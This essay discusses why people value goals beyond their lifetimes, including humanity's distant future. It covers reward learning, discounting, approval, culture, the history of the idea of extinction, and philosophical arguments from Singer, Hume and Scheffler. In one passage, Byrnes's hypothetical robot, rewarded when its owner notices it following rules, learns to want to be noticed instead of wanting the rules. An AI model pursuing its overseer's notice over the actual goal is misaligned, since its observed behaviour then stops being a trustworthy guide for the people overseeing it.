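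One reader of *Rationalists don't care about the future*, a LessWrong essay on discounting, suggested that a process like this may turn preferences that seem instrumental to a person into ones that seem intrinsic. They would only seem intrinsic, because value of this kind is still a forecast of reward. If the field ran out of good problems, the philosopher's interest in humanity's future would fade like the mouse's interest in the smell of cheese, as we would expect on the deflationary view of Bostrom.

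In his own answer to the 2022 question, Lukas Gloor describes a more complete break. He thinks some people form what he calls life goals. They adopt an objective because it meets some need, then identify with it more and separate success at it from that need. A person can choose a life goal without expecting it to make their life happier. They only have to feel most satisfied with that choice when they make it, as they imagine the life it would give them. Gloor adds that the new identity probably needs some reinforcement early on, or it wouldn't last. In this account, the objective can lie centuries away because the reward comes when the person commits to it.

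If someone with a life goal finds out that her work is useless, Gloor's account predicts that she will drop it and look for something that helps, even if she was enjoying herself. The learning rule predicts that she will carry on, if she is interested only because she expects to enjoy the problems.

There is also a way to value things one has never met without any means turning into an end. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had occasion to run away from one. He works the value out from others that he already has, such as staying healthy. He writes the value of an outcome *o* as

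*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + the sum of *o*'s impacts on other outcomes,

where *r*(*o*) is what *o* is worth in itself. Each impact is the expected value of some other outcome if *o* happens, minus its expected value if *o* doesn't. His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose that having flu is worth −10 to her and avoiding it 0, and that the vaccine cuts her risk from 40% to 10%. Her expected loss falls from 4 to 1, so the vaccine is worth 3 to her, although she gets nothing out of the injection itself.

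De Font-Reaulx says this is why we can predict that other people would hate a catastrophe that nobody has lived through, since it would damage things they care about more fundamentally. That is convincing for a catastrophe next year, but if everything Miriam values for its own sake ends with her life, extinction in the year 3000 affects none of it, and the formula gives it a value of zero. For her to care about that extinction, at least one of her basic values must have no end date, such as a wish for people to do well whenever they live. The formula can apply that wish to new cases, but Miriam has to get it from somewhere else, perhaps by generalising from people she has met.

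### The discounting objection

Learners usually give a reward less weight the longer it takes to arrive. Suppose a very patient learner multiplies a benefit's weight by 0.9999 for each day of delay. A benefit a year away keeps 96% of its weight, and one a century away keeps about 2.6%. A benefit a thousand years away, or about 365,000 days, keeps only about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ of its weight (0.9999³⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰), so it should have almost no effect on what the learner does.

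Very large stakes can offset discounting only over limited distances in time. Bostrom thinks a century's delay would lose 10³⁸ lives. At a distance of a thousand years, those lives could still outweigh almost anything if the learner added them all up, though people's feelings don't grow in proportion to numbers. At ten thousand years, the discount factor is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹, so 10³⁸ lives count for far less than one life now.

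*Rationalists don’t care about the future* applies the same reasoning to the settlement of space. It imagines a civilisation that spreads out from the centre of the galaxy at the speed of light, with benefits losing half their weight for every ten years of delay, roughly in line with returns on investment. At first, the number of stars it has reached grows with about the square of the time, and exponential discounting always overtakes growth of that kind. By the essay's own formula, everything after the first thousand years contributes about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ of the total. (The essay goes further and gives the first ten years alone 97% of the total, but it has swapped two parts of the sum. The right figure is 3%.)

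Readers of the essay objected that a person's savings habits don't reveal how much they care about future lives. Somebody who wanted only to help people in the distant future would also prefer £100 today to £100 in ten years, because she could invest it for them. The essay's argument for exponential discounting was that other kinds make people reverse their preferences merely because time has passed, but someone who doesn't discount at all also avoids such reversals. One reader added that the proof applies only to agents that must add up expected rewards using a fixed weighting measured from the present, and that people may not work like that.

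The best reply to the question of what causes people's values comes from a footnote in Byrnes's *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023). Byrnes thinks the brain favours whatever thought is rewarding at the moment of thinking it, rather than maximising a discounted sum of future rewards. To predict whether Carol will take cocaine, we should ask whether the thought "I'm going to do cocaine" appeals to her when it comes into her head, not whether the drug will bring her rewards later or whether she expects it to.

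A thought can include a plan with consequences far in the future. If the thought that people will be living well in the year 3000 is pleasant, the pleasure comes today, when the thought occurs. Discounting would reduce the effect of a reward that arrived long after the thought, but this pleasure arrives with the thought, so it isn't discounted, however distant the imagined future is.

Such rewards can also come very often. In the same essay, Byrnes explains why parents have so little control over what their children come to value. Parents may praise a child a few times a day, he says, while a child who finds defiant thoughts rewarding may get that reward 3,000 times a day. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest how someone who likes thinking about humanity's future could get frequent rewards for thinking about a goal she won't live to see achieved.

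### Why so few people care this much

This reply to the discounting objection shows that reward learning could produce a concern for the far future. But it seems compatible with whatever people do. If a woman spends her life trying to prevent extinction and her brother never thinks about it, we can explain both by saying that the thought of preventing it appeals to her and not to him. That makes the reply as hard to test as the strong reading of claim 1.

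My worked example, so to speak, has the same weakness in numbers.

If the girl had a third feature, "a present person is helped", in addition to her two, the same experiences, starting from zero, would leave help with a weight of 0.5 instead of 1. If she had only that third feature, she would place no value on future people. Anyone who can choose the features after seeing what a person values can therefore explain any person's values.

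With only the original two features, the example predicts that nearly everyone will care about future people as much as about present ones, and they clearly don't. It predicts this because everyone spends a lot of time with people they aren't helping, which is the experience that separates help from presence.

A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 essay points out that for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, though many people lived with slaves and saw them suffer every day. If people can fail to feel compassion for somebody in the same house, distance in time can't be the only obstacle to compassion. The commenter thinks that compassion for everyone everywhere comes largely from culture and explicit reasoning, and that some people now feel it strongly because they have encountered the idea so often.

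Byrnes thinks this overstates the gap between such ideas and human instinct, because people have many innate drives, including compassion, spite and curiosity, and every movement draws on at least one. A cause that appeals to none of them, such as making trees have an even number of leaves, attracts no campaigners. Which drives win is complicated and depends partly on personality. Another commenter guesses that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing the button that harms the aliens. Byrnes accepts the point and says he usually brings up human kindness to show that such a motive is possible, without claiming anything about how common it is.

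That is a fair use of the theory, but it doesn't explain why the concern is rare. Perhaps most people seldom think about the far future, or feel little when they do, or feel a concern that gradually weakens because of the sacrifices it requires. All three explanations are compatible with reward learning, but evidence could distinguish them. If the third is right, the concern should weaken in people who make long sacrifices for it and get nothing back. If Byrnes is right that this kind of learning stops when nobody is present, those sacrifices should weaken it much less.

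In his two essays, Byrnes also holds that a few things people learn as children, such as accents and some phobias, stay with them, but that most habits of thought keep changing as people move, change jobs and make new friends. Over the years, people settle into the habits that suit their innate rewards, which differ from person to person and are partly inherited. If concern for the far future works like this, a childhood full of talk about future generations should have little lasting effect on it, and relatives who grew up apart should still resemble each other in how much they care.

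## Theories of approval and culture

A woman who enjoys thinking about humanity's distant future gets a reward whenever she does it, but something must first make the thought enjoyable. Byrnes's later essays suggest that other people very often do this.

### Pride as a daily reward

Byrnes gives his fullest account in *Social drives 2* (2025). He hypothesizes that a circuit deep in the brain produces reward in response to what other people seem to feel. As far as he knows, nobody has yet found the neurons that would mark another person as a friend or an enemy. In the companion essay *Social drives 1*, he divides the circuit's effects into four kinds of reward, including sympathy reward and approval reward. Sympathy reward makes it pleasant when a friend is happy and unpleasant when the friend suffers. Approval reward depends on how the friend feels about you.

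Suppose a student called Anna tells a friend she wants to spend her career preventing human extinction, and he is visibly pleased. Her brain rewards her because his pleasure is about her. The reward is larger the more she likes him and the more important he seems to her, which is why Byrnes often refers to "friends and idols".

Later, when she is alone, Anna briefly wonders how she would look to him now and gets a weaker version of the same reward, which she can have at any time. Byrnes thinks nearly everyone is addicted to this. He guesses that some people might do it 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. He once noticed an urge to reread his own posts after someone he respected had praised them, and decided that he was imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

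People sometimes call this feeling pride, and it can change what the girl in the example learns. She stopped giving up her Saturdays because each one brought a reward of −0.2. Suppose she now thinks fifty times a day of how her friends would see her, and each thought brings a reward of 0.01. That adds 0.5, so a Saturday brings 0.3. She learns to expect a mildly pleasant day and keeps giving up her Saturdays. None of the fifty rewards depends on whether her work will help anybody, so pride could keep her going just as well if the work were useless.

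Byrnes's *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, published a month later, applies this to ordinary plans. An 18-year-old who hopes to be a doctor in 15 years takes a chemistry class now, although being a doctor has never rewarded her. Someone saving for a car is probably proud of his plan and telling his friends about it, so the present is less unpleasant for him than it seems. Byrnes claims that people almost always start on a distant plan because of an immediate reward of this kind.

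His example closest to the puzzle is earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job to give the money to charity. He says most people who hear of it assume that the donor really wants the salary. It has become more common over the past decade, and he thinks this is probably because a community now admires it. But communities also supply arguments and practical advice, so the growth doesn't show that admiration was the cause.

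In Byrnes's account, approval can teach people to care, and not just to be seen caring, because human reward responds to what a person is thinking. If Anna fakes her concern, she knows she is faking, and she can imagine what her friends would think of that. Byrnes says the desires people regard as truly their own are roughly those that would impress their friends and idols "if they could read our minds". He contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button on noticing it follow the rules. Byrnes thinks the robot would learn to want its owner to notice.

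Byrnes illustrates this with somebody who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire the outdoors, she will think of the walk as what she really wants and the book as a bad habit, and she will use willpower to make herself walk. With bookish friends, she will do the reverse. By the same reasoning, Anna will see a lazy weekend as a lapse and her concern for the future as her real self, and she will try to protect that concern. So approval can produce a value that doesn't feel like a wish for approval, although he also attributes flattery, lying and jockeying for credit to the same reward.

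The psychologist Daniel Sznycer suggests something similar about pride. In a news report by Estrada, he calls it an internal reward that draws people towards acts that make others value them. His co-author Leda Cosmides adds that people can't act at random and find out only afterwards what wins approval. The feeling therefore has to come early enough to guide what they do. But Sznycer has in mind a world without hospitals or police, where people needed their neighbours to value them. In that world, someone preoccupied with people a thousand years in the future would have been little help to an injured neighbour. The theory therefore explains Anna's desire for her friends' approval much better than it explains why they approve of concern for the distant future.

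### Values learned through language

Beren Millidge, who has studied neuroscience and machine learning, thinks values are mostly social constructions that people learn through language, and that innate drives only loosely anchor them. A child's brain is always learning to predict what she will see and hear, and much of what she hears is people judging one another. To predict these judgments, she needs concepts such as honesty and cruelty, which she can learn without reward, much as a language model does.

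She then has to start caring about them. Direct praise and blame help, as do words like "good" and "right", which already feel positive to her. When people keep mentioning two things together, her brain stores the concepts close to each other, and her liking for one spreads to the other even if they have no logical connection. Millidge thinks that most propaganda works this way, and that this explains why people who agree on one political question tend to agree on unrelated ones.

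A person relies more on these values when her life is comfortable. Innate rewards guide people who are hungry or in danger, but they give little guidance to someone who is safe and well fed. She has to ask what she *should* do, and most of the answer comes from her culture. She can plan directly from that answer, and her brain can also learn to generate its own rewards for living up to it.

On this account, a student who often hears people mention future generations alongside wisdom and responsibility may come to care about those generations without anyone praising her for it. How many centuries away they are makes no difference, because her concern comes from which words people use together. Millidge calls his theory speculative and is almost sure that it is wrong in places. The theory also suggests that this kind of concern will usually be weak. Millidge points out that utilitarianism took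 thousands of years to invent, that almost everyone finds it hard to feel, and that hardly anybody lives by it. He also says that cultural roles start to collapse when they threaten people's basic needs.

Millidge and Byrnes disagree about whether copying needs a reward. Byrnes thinks that people absorb culture because they want to, and that they mostly want to be like those they admire. A 13-year-old ignores much of what 40-year-olds say but eagerly copies 17-year-olds. If people absorbed whatever they heard often enough, parents and teachers would have far more influence than they do. Millidge can reply with his claim that people give more weight to what they hear from those they feel close to, but then the two theories predict much the same behaviour. The theories still differ on the original puzzle, because only Byrnes's is compatible with the claim that all values come from frequent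 reward.

Wei Dai's view that morality is largely a status game is bleaker than either. Millidge thinks societies developed their values over a very long time, partly because large groups need them to hold together, and someone can follow such values without thinking about status. Dai thinks people have morality so that they can win, or at least not lose, the local competition for status. Dai admits that this makes it surprising that more than a handful of people even try to be impartial, and suspects that philosophy is part of the reason they do. Bostrom's concern is nearly the same puzzle, and the commenter who raised it made nearly the same guess.

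A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that "status" seemed to be a magic word that could explain anything. Dai replied that without status, it is hard to explain why moral beliefs vary so much between communities, why people drop their principles without having met an argument against them, and why whole groups become extreme. Another reader offered ordinary explanations for all three. People grow up in different cultures, they have conflicting motives, and moderates leave a group as it becomes more radical, which radicalises it further. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* raises a similar doubt about whether people in every culture pursue one recognisable thing called status. Perhaps they only seem to because we see what people pursue and then call it status.

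Dai makes the testable prediction that even someone who sincerely wants to do the most good may stop when the people around them start to admire something else. Millidge would expect a slower change, since he thinks habits of thought often outlast the values behind them.

Morality may also have evolved partly as an alternative to siding with high-status people. DeScioli and Kurzban (2013), in *A Solution to the Mysteries of Morality*, argue that moral condemnation helps bystanders to a quarrel choose the same side, which makes fights less damaging. Bystanders could also do this by siding with whoever had the higher status, but powerful people could then exploit everyone else. Neither theory gives an obvious reason to care about the year 3000, because people living then can't raise anyone's standing today and nobody alive now will witness their quarrels.

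### When people first had the idea of extinction

Historical evidence supports the 2022 commenter's claim that culture had to produce the idea first, at least for human extinction. Thomas Moynihan argues in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* that nobody had, or could have had, this idea until a few centuries ago. People have always told stories about the end of the world, but ancient myths don't describe a physical universe that carries on without us.

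In *Existential risk and human extinction* (2020), Moynihan identifies two beliefs that kept people from seeing that humanity could go extinct. One was the principle of plenitude, roughly the idea that whatever can exist will exist, which implied that no species could be lost for good. The other was that the universe is inherently moral and wouldn't allow such a loss. He thinks three developments changed this. Geologists uncovered a history of catastrophes, the study of populations led people to see humanity as one vulnerable species among others, and probability theory gave them a way to assess remote dangers. His thesis, *The intellectual discovery of human extinction* (2019), places these developments in the eighteenth century. It adds that people also had to accept that the universe contains no justice or value of its own, so it is up to them to protect what they value.

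That last step may matter most for motivation. Someone who expects goodness to reappear elsewhere has little reason to dread its loss here, and Bostrom's image of suns lighting empty rooms is sad only if nobody else will occupy them.

Writers took up the idea quickly. In 1826, Mary Shelley published *The Last Man*, a novel in which an epidemic destroys humanity. According to RSN's *Apocalypse, Constantly*, the subject was already considered unoriginal. Two other works called "The Last Man" and a poem called "The Death of the World" came out in Britain that year. In 1895, H. G. Wells imagined the end of all life on Earth in *The Time Machine*. Bostrom's paper on astronomical waste appeared 177 years after Shelley's novel, so for most of the time that people have had the idea of extinction, hardly anybody has made a career of preventing it. People may not have cared much, or they may have thought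 that nothing could be done about a plague or a dying sun.

The same article also points out that the fears in these stories are much older than science, citing the biblical books of Daniel and Revelation. That doesn't quite contradict Moynihan, because his claim is about natural, final extinction. In Revelation the end comes with a judgement and a new world, so what matters survives. Salon's *We’re all gonna die!* (2023) agrees with him that for most of history people didn't think the end could really happen. Still, it is hard to prove that nobody ever had this thought, especially since most people in the past left no writing. Moynihan also isn't a neutral observer, since Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* introduces him as working with the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran.

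If Moynihan is even roughly right, a specific wish to prevent human extinction can't be an inherited instinct, because evolution couldn't have produced one in a few centuries. The wish could still draw on something much older, such as care for children or loyalty to a group.

### Heaven and cathedrals

People had goals beyond their own lifetimes long before they had the modern idea of extinction. For many centuries, Christians and Muslims have fasted, given away money and sometimes accepted death in the hope of a life to come. They learn this hope from parents and clergy rather than from experiencing the afterlife, and prayers, festivals and the respect of fellow believers reward them every week. Many believers also think that God sees what they do and knows what they think. If Byrnes is right about imagined approval, such a God is an ideal audience because believers think he is always present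 and cannot be deceived.

Religion therefore shows that teaching and ritual can sustain effort towards something that never gives feedback in this life. But a believer who hopes for heaven expects to enjoy it himself, which is different from wanting strangers to live well after his death. Religious duties towards descendants or the community are a better comparison, although those may also come with a promise of heaven.

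Great buildings seem to be a closer example of a goal that pays off only after death. Builders began Cologne Cathedral in 1248 and finished it in 1880, and the masons who laid its foundations must have known that they wouldn't see the towers. But a mason had his wages, his workmates and a wall that got higher each year. A donor could expect prayers for his soul and the gratitude of the town. Both could work towards the finished cathedral while getting their rewards from these other things.

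Cologne Cathedral took 632 years to complete, but nobody had to sustain a single goal for that long. Work largely stopped in the sixteenth century, and the people who restarted it in 1842 wanted a symbol of German unity as well as a church. Each generation could see the half-built tower and take up the work for its own reasons. People who work to prevent extinction have no such visible progress to show others, because success means that an event doesn't occur.

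### People who cared alone

Some people have cared about the distant future without any group to admire them for it. Bostrom says he was one of them until he went online. Byrnes explains such cases by saying that people who think they are rebelling against society are almost always following norms from somewhere else, perhaps those of a historical figure or a film character. If so, the young Bostrom may have wanted to deserve the respect of the dead philosophers he was reading.

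Approval from a small group can also be enough to sustain such a goal. Japan's rulers banned Christianity in 1614, and some families around Nagasaki practiced it in secret for about 250 years, with almost no contact with priests. They faced intense disapproval from the rest of the country, but they had each other, their prayers and an imagined audience in heaven.

The explanation that loners seek an imaginary admirer's approval is hard to disprove, because we can invent such an admirer for any loner. A fairer test would be to interrupt people at random moments and ask whose opinion they had in mind. Even that might fail, since Byrnes thinks people often don't notice that they have someone's opinion in mind.

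He thinks sociopaths should feel little or no approval reward, because their bodily arousal is unusually weak. If pride sustains distant goals, sociopaths should rarely stick with unselfish ones. But he thinks weak arousal also reduces their sympathy, so even if they rarely do, we couldn't tell whether the cause is a lack of pride or a lack of compassion.

### Why a group admires one cause and not another

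Approval explains why people keep a value their group already admires, but it does much less to explain why the group chose that value. A commenter on *Social drives 2* made this objection about punishment, arguing that if nobody had ever seen people punish rule-breakers, nobody would expect to win approval by doing it, so the practice must have started for some other reason.

Byrnes replied with a two-step model. First, people learn from everyday conflicts that others get angry with those who do things they dislike. For example, Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents have to choose one. Alice gets angry with Beth for campaigning for sushi because it makes her evening worse, not because she wants approval. Second, people use what they have learned to seek approval. Suppose Carol wants to impress Doris, who values honesty. Carol gets angry with a liar because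 she knows Doris will conclude that she dislikes lying. The commenter found this model plausible.

If concern for the far future spread in the same way, somebody first cared about it for another reason, such as compassion, curiosity or an argument, and others adopted it because they admired that person. Approval may therefore explain why many of Bostrom's followers care about the far future, but not why Bostrom does. Byrnes also says that people can end up caring deeply about almost anything through approval, and that nobody could predict what.

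Two essays on the blog Overcoming Bias offer ways to narrow the possibilities. *Dreamtime Social Games* suggests that societies under threat give more status to whatever helps them survive, such as hunting in a famine or fighting in a war, and go back to admiring abilities with less obvious uses when life is secure. *Morally Full Of Ourselves* adds that people in rich countries may see themselves as ancient elites did, and so care about causes far beyond their own neighbourhood. This could explain why concern for all humanity has grown in comfortable societies. But people who want to feel like aristocrats could satisfy that wish in other ways, such as supporting the opera, and neither essay explains why some people choose goals as distant as the year 3000.

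### Losing the group

The approval theory makes predictions about what happens when people lose their group, but ordinary friendships are a poor test because people choose their friends. Byrnes says that if his friends disapproved of his interests, he might stop talking about them, or drift away and find friends who liked those interests. We would therefore expect people who care about the far future to know each other whether or not approval caused them to care. The most informative cases would be people who lost their group for an unrelated reason, such as moving to another town because a parent was ill.

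If approval works as Byrnes thinks compassion does, with learning switched off when nobody is around, people's concern for approval could survive isolation. A woman who moves to a remote farm could feel her old friends' imagined admiration for years, because nothing there would correct the feeling.

Moving among new people should make much more difference. Suppose the girl who spends her Saturdays on a cause moves to a town where people find it ridiculous. She comes to care what they think, and each thought of how she looks to others is now worth 0.002 instead of 0.01. Fifty of these thoughts add only 0.1, a Saturday brings −0.1, and she gradually learns to stay at home. Keeping her donations secret wouldn't prevent this, since she would still know what her new friends would say.

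If compassion motivates her, the move should affect her much less, as long as she still pictures people suffering when she thinks of the future. Millidge would expect her concern to fade slowly as she got used to hearing people mention it alongside words like "silly", and to last longer if she kept reading the old books. Comparing people who end up alone with people who end up among scoffers could help separate these explanations. If both groups cared as much after ten years as they did at the start, approval would be a poor explanation of why they continued, whatever first drew them in.

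## Philosophical accounts: reason and attachment

An argument might first draw someone to a goal that pays off only after their death. The commenter who brought up Bostrom in 2022 guessed that some people value philosophy and following its correct conclusions. Such people might come to care about the year 3000 much as a geometry student comes to believe a theorem, by accepting each step until they reach a conclusion they hadn't planned on.

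### From ordinary premises to the far future

The usual argument has four premises.

1. Suffering is bad and a good life is good, no matter whose it is.
2. Dates don't matter in themselves. A toothache in 2300 will hurt as much as one today.
3. More good lives are better than fewer.
4. The future could contain far more people than are alive now, and what people do today can affect whether those lives happen and how well they go.

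Anyone who accepts all four premises should conclude that effects on the far future matter a great deal. With Bostrom's numbers in the fourth premise, those effects matter more than almost anything else. None of the premises sounds extreme, but a critic can reject any of the last three without being obviously unreasonable.

Premise 3 is probably the easiest to reject, and anyone who takes a person-affecting view rejects it. Beard and Kaczmarek's *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* discusses a case from the economist Partha Dasgupta that supports this view. A man is about to die. We can save him, and he will have 50 more happy years, or we can let him die and create a new person who will have 50 equally happy years. Many people still feel a stronger duty to save the man. The new person would lose nothing by never existing, because there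 would be nobody to bear the loss. Somebody who reasons like this can still object to burying poison that will leak in 500 years, because it will harm people who exist by then.

A critic of premise 2 can appeal to special duties. A father may look after his own daughter first without thinking that she is worth more than other children. Beard and Kaczmarek report that the philosopher Andreas Mogensen has suggested whole generations may be related in a similar way. Collectively, the next generation are our children, and later generations are more and more distant relatives. People alive now might therefore have reason to care more about the next generation than about later ones, even if when someone lives doesn't matter in itself.

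Premise 4 depends partly on how long humanity is likely to last. In his work on climate change, the economist Nicholas Stern assumed a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year. At that rate, humanity has about a 37% chance of lasting another thousand years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. Someone who accepts this figure and thinks nobody can lower it should expect the distant future to be empty.

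A person may accept the whole argument and still feel no desire to act on it. Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, has asked why a ranking of possible populations should motivate us at all. People hold many beliefs about what would be best without acting on them.

### Whether a belief can move anyone by itself

As the philosopher Peter Singer explains in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that reason can direct the desires people already have but can't oppose them or create new ones. What feels like a struggle between reason and passion, such as choosing between an exciting lover and a more fulfilling marriage, is really a struggle between a strong, brief desire and a calmer, more lasting one. Hume also wrote in the *Treatise* that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on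 one's finger. On his view, a woman who doesn't mind human extinction hasn't made a mistake that an argument could correct. An argument can change her attitude only by showing that extinction would frustrate something she already wants.

Thomas Nagel disagreed in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Someone who knows she will be thirsty on tomorrow's walk packs water today, although she isn't thirsty now. Nagel thought she can do this simply because she recognises that she will have a reason to drink. He argued that other people's needs can move her similarly, because she recognises that she is one person among many who are equally real. A follower of Hume would reply that she already wants to be comfortable tomorrow, and that someone without this desire wouldn't pack the water.

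Both sides agree that the woman who packs water wants to have it with her, but they disagree about whether she began to want it before or after she saw the reason. Watching people act therefore won't show which side is right. The strong reading of claim 1 depends on the same question, because it fails if an argument can create a desire that doesn't come from an earlier one.

### The escalator

Singer compares reasoning to stepping onto an escalator whose top is out of sight. He tells a story about the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who saw a theorem in an open copy of Euclid and swore that it was impossible. Hobbes read the proof, then the earlier proofs it relied on, and became convinced that the theorem was true.

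Singer thinks ethics developed in a similar way. Suppose a woman takes nuts that another member of her tribe has gathered, but objects when anyone takes hers. When the others ask what the difference is, "because they're mine" won't satisfy them, so she has to give a reason that anyone could use. She might claim a larger share because she is the best warrior, but then she must accept a smaller one when her strength fades. Once she has admitted that her interests count for no more than her neighbour's, somebody can ask why her tribe's interests should count for more than another tribe's. She can't answer "because it's my tribe", since she has already had to give up that kind of reason. By the same reasoning, she can't put the interests of people in her own century first just because it is hers.

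Singer would stop widening the circle of concern only when it includes every being whose welfare our actions can affect. It isn't clear whether that includes the people in Bostrom's calculation. Singer tries to decide impartially by imagining living the lives of everyone affected by a choice. When he imagines being a mountain, he finds "a perfect blank", and he concludes that nothing we do matters to the mountain. If humanity dies out, imagining being the people who would have lived gives the same blank. Singer's escalator argument easily extends concern to people who will exist, but it also needs premise 3 to extend concern to those who may never exist.

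Singer cites British blood donors as evidence that people do care about strangers. The donors weren't paid and never learned who received their blood. When the researcher Richard Titmuss asked thousands of them why they had first donated, fewer than 2% gave a self-interested reason. But Singer notes that 94% of people in Britain didn't give blood, and many of them must have reasoned at least as well as the donors.

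He also observes that Jewish, Chinese, Indian and Stoic thinkers all arrived at something like the rule that we should treat others as we want them to treat us. He thinks this agreement would be surprising if ethics were only an evolved tendency to help relatives and people who help us in return. But the agreement could also arise because societies everywhere have quarrels to settle and such a rule helps settle them. A person could also follow the rule with everyone she met without ever thinking about the distant future.

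In a 2011 afterword, Singer discusses a challenge from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told people about a taboo act that had harmed nobody and asked whether it was wrong. Most immediately said it was. When they found that their reasons didn't fit the story, they kept the verdict and looked for other reasons, and many finally said they just knew it was wrong. If people usually reason like this, a philosopher may care about the far future before finding an argument for doing so.

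In reply, Singer cites brain scans by Joshua Greene and colleagues. Most people say it would be wrong to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. The minority who approved showed more activity than the rest in parts of the brain linked to deliberate thought. Singer takes this to show that reasoning can overcome a first emotional response, though he notes that other researchers have questioned the results. Even if the results are right, these people only gave an opinion in a scanner, which is much easier than making sacrifices for thirty years.

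According to Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (2024), Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek think our evolutionary origins cast doubt on selfish values but not on impartial benevolence. Natural selection explains why we would favour ourselves whether or not we should, but it doesn't explain as readily why anyone would care equally about everyone. Sharon Street and Richard Joyce, among others, think evolution casts doubt on moral values much more widely. Even if Singer and de Lazari-Radek are right, reason isn't the only other possible explanation for impartial benevolence. The girl who learned to help people in the room came to value helping future people by generalising, without considering any argument.

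### Caring about people or about being right

Singer agrees with Hume that reason can't produce action without some desire, but he thinks reasoning can lead people to form new desires. People built cars for transport, then found they liked driving and went out on Sunday afternoons just to drive. In the same way, people begin to reason impartially because they have to justify themselves to others, then find that they prefer to act on their conclusions. They dislike inconsistency and want to get rid of it, much as a hungry person wants to eat.

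This clarifies the 2022 commenter's guess. Valuing philosophy would mean wanting one's beliefs and actions to be right and consistent with each other.

The philosopher Michael Smith raised a well-known objection to motives of this kind in *The Moral Problem* (1994). When a good person changes her mind about what is right, her motives usually change too. If a friend convinces her that she was about to vote for the wrong party, she will want to vote for the other one. One explanation is that she has a single general desire to do whatever is right. Smith thought this made good people look worse than they are, because they care directly about their children, their friends and fairness, and not as ways of doing the right thing. He called a desire to do right as such, from which all other concerns follow, a fetish.

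Applied to this puzzle, Smith's objection implies that someone who mainly wants to follow correct conclusions doesn't really care about future people. He helps them because he is convinced by an argument that he should, and he would stop if he found a better argument for doing something else.

But this is an objection to thinking that *good* people are motivated by a desire to do right as such, and some people may actually be motivated that way. Bostrom has worked out in detail what follows from two conflicting moral positions, which is easier to understand if he values philosophy than if he simply loves future people. A desire to do right as such can also be admirable. A farmer who begins to doubt whether he treats his animals properly, and wants to do right by them whatever that involves, doesn't seem to have a fetish. He can care about both the animals and being right.

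Smith's distinction suggests a test. Suppose two women work to prevent extinction, and both become convinced that premise 3 is false. The one who cares mainly about being right should lose interest quickly, while the one who loves the idea of people living well in the distant future should look for a flaw in the argument against the premise, or keep working even if she finds none.

### Whether the desire for consistency is only another reward

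A child could learn from ordinary rewards to want consistency. Her teacher praises her when she gets her sums right, her brother laughs when she contradicts herself, and she enjoys solving puzzles. By eighteen, she finds it uncomfortable to act against what she believes. She comes across the argument about the far future and accepts its premises. She realises that she has never considered future people, and this bothers her until she does something to help them.

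In this story, Hume is right that a desire came first, and Singer is right that reasoning gave her a concern she didn't have before. As with the girl who learned to value helping, claim 1 survives and claim 2 is false. (Singer suggests that the dislike of inconsistency goes back to the importance of reasoning in human evolution. If so, it may be partly innate, but the discomfort is still immediate and frequent.)

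So reward explains why she wants to be consistent, but not why consistency led her to future people rather than to the opera. We have to look at the argument to explain that, just as we would have to look at Euclid's proofs to explain what Hobbes came to believe, however much he enjoyed geometry.

This makes the account more informative than the theory of approval, according to which people can come to care about almost anything. A concern that comes from this argument should be impartial, grow with the number of people affected, and weaken when somebody refutes a premise. Experiments on giving can test some of these predictions.

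But as Singer admits, people can easily satisfy the desire for consistency in other ways. They can adopt an implausible belief that removes the inconsistency, or stop thinking about the subject. They can also recommend impartial principles in public while privately looking after themselves, although Singer thinks most people would find living hypocritically uncomfortable. These escapes are especially easy when the people affected live in the future, because someone from the year 3000 cannot demand an explanation as the owner of the stolen nuts can. The eighteen-year-old will feel pressure only if she puts it on herself or if living people keep raising the subject. If other people raise it, much of her motivation may come from their approval.

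This helps explain why the concern is rare. A person has to accept every premise, notice that her life doesn't fit them, care a good deal about the mismatch, and not resolve it in some easier way. She also has to overcome her desires for her own good and her family's, which are much older and usually stronger.

### Scheffler's asteroid

Scheffler thinks our concern about future generations comes from what we are already attached to, and that philosophers have been wrong to trace it to an impartial principle.

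In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler imagines you know that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. He expects that you would be deeply dismayed and would lose interest in much of what you do. A cancer researcher, for example, would have little reason to continue work that might take decades to produce a treatment. Scheffler thinks many people would also see less point in writing books, improving their towns or having children.

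Some of this dismay would be for friends and relatives who die in the collision. Scheffler therefore adds a second case, borrowed from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everybody becomes infertile. Nobody dies early, but within about a century no people are left. He thinks the prospect would be just as depressing. If he is right, people can mind the absence of future generations without pitying any victim, which is hard to explain with Byrnes's account of compassion.

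These are predictions about how people would feel, and other philosophers have made different ones. In a reply in the same book, Susan Wolf suggested that people might get over the shock and find purpose in looking after one another.

In lectures at Oxford in 2015, Scheffler gave four kinds of reason for caring about later generations. The first is love of humanity, which makes us want it to survive. The second is our own interest, since much of what makes our lives worthwhile depends on others carrying on after us. The third is that we value things such as music, science and the places we know, and wanting them to last is part of valuing them. The fourth is a kind of reciprocity between generations. Future people depend on us to leave them a world they can live in, and we depend on them because our activities would lose much of their point without them.

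Scheffler distinguishes valuing a thing from believing it is valuable. You may believe thousands of antique rugs are valuable, but you value the one that has been in your family for generations. You would be upset if somebody damaged it, and you feel responsible for looking after it. He thinks you have to know a thing to be attached to it in this way. You can't value the friends you will make in ten years as you value the friends you have now. So our concern for the future grows out of attachments to things that exist now or existed in the past.

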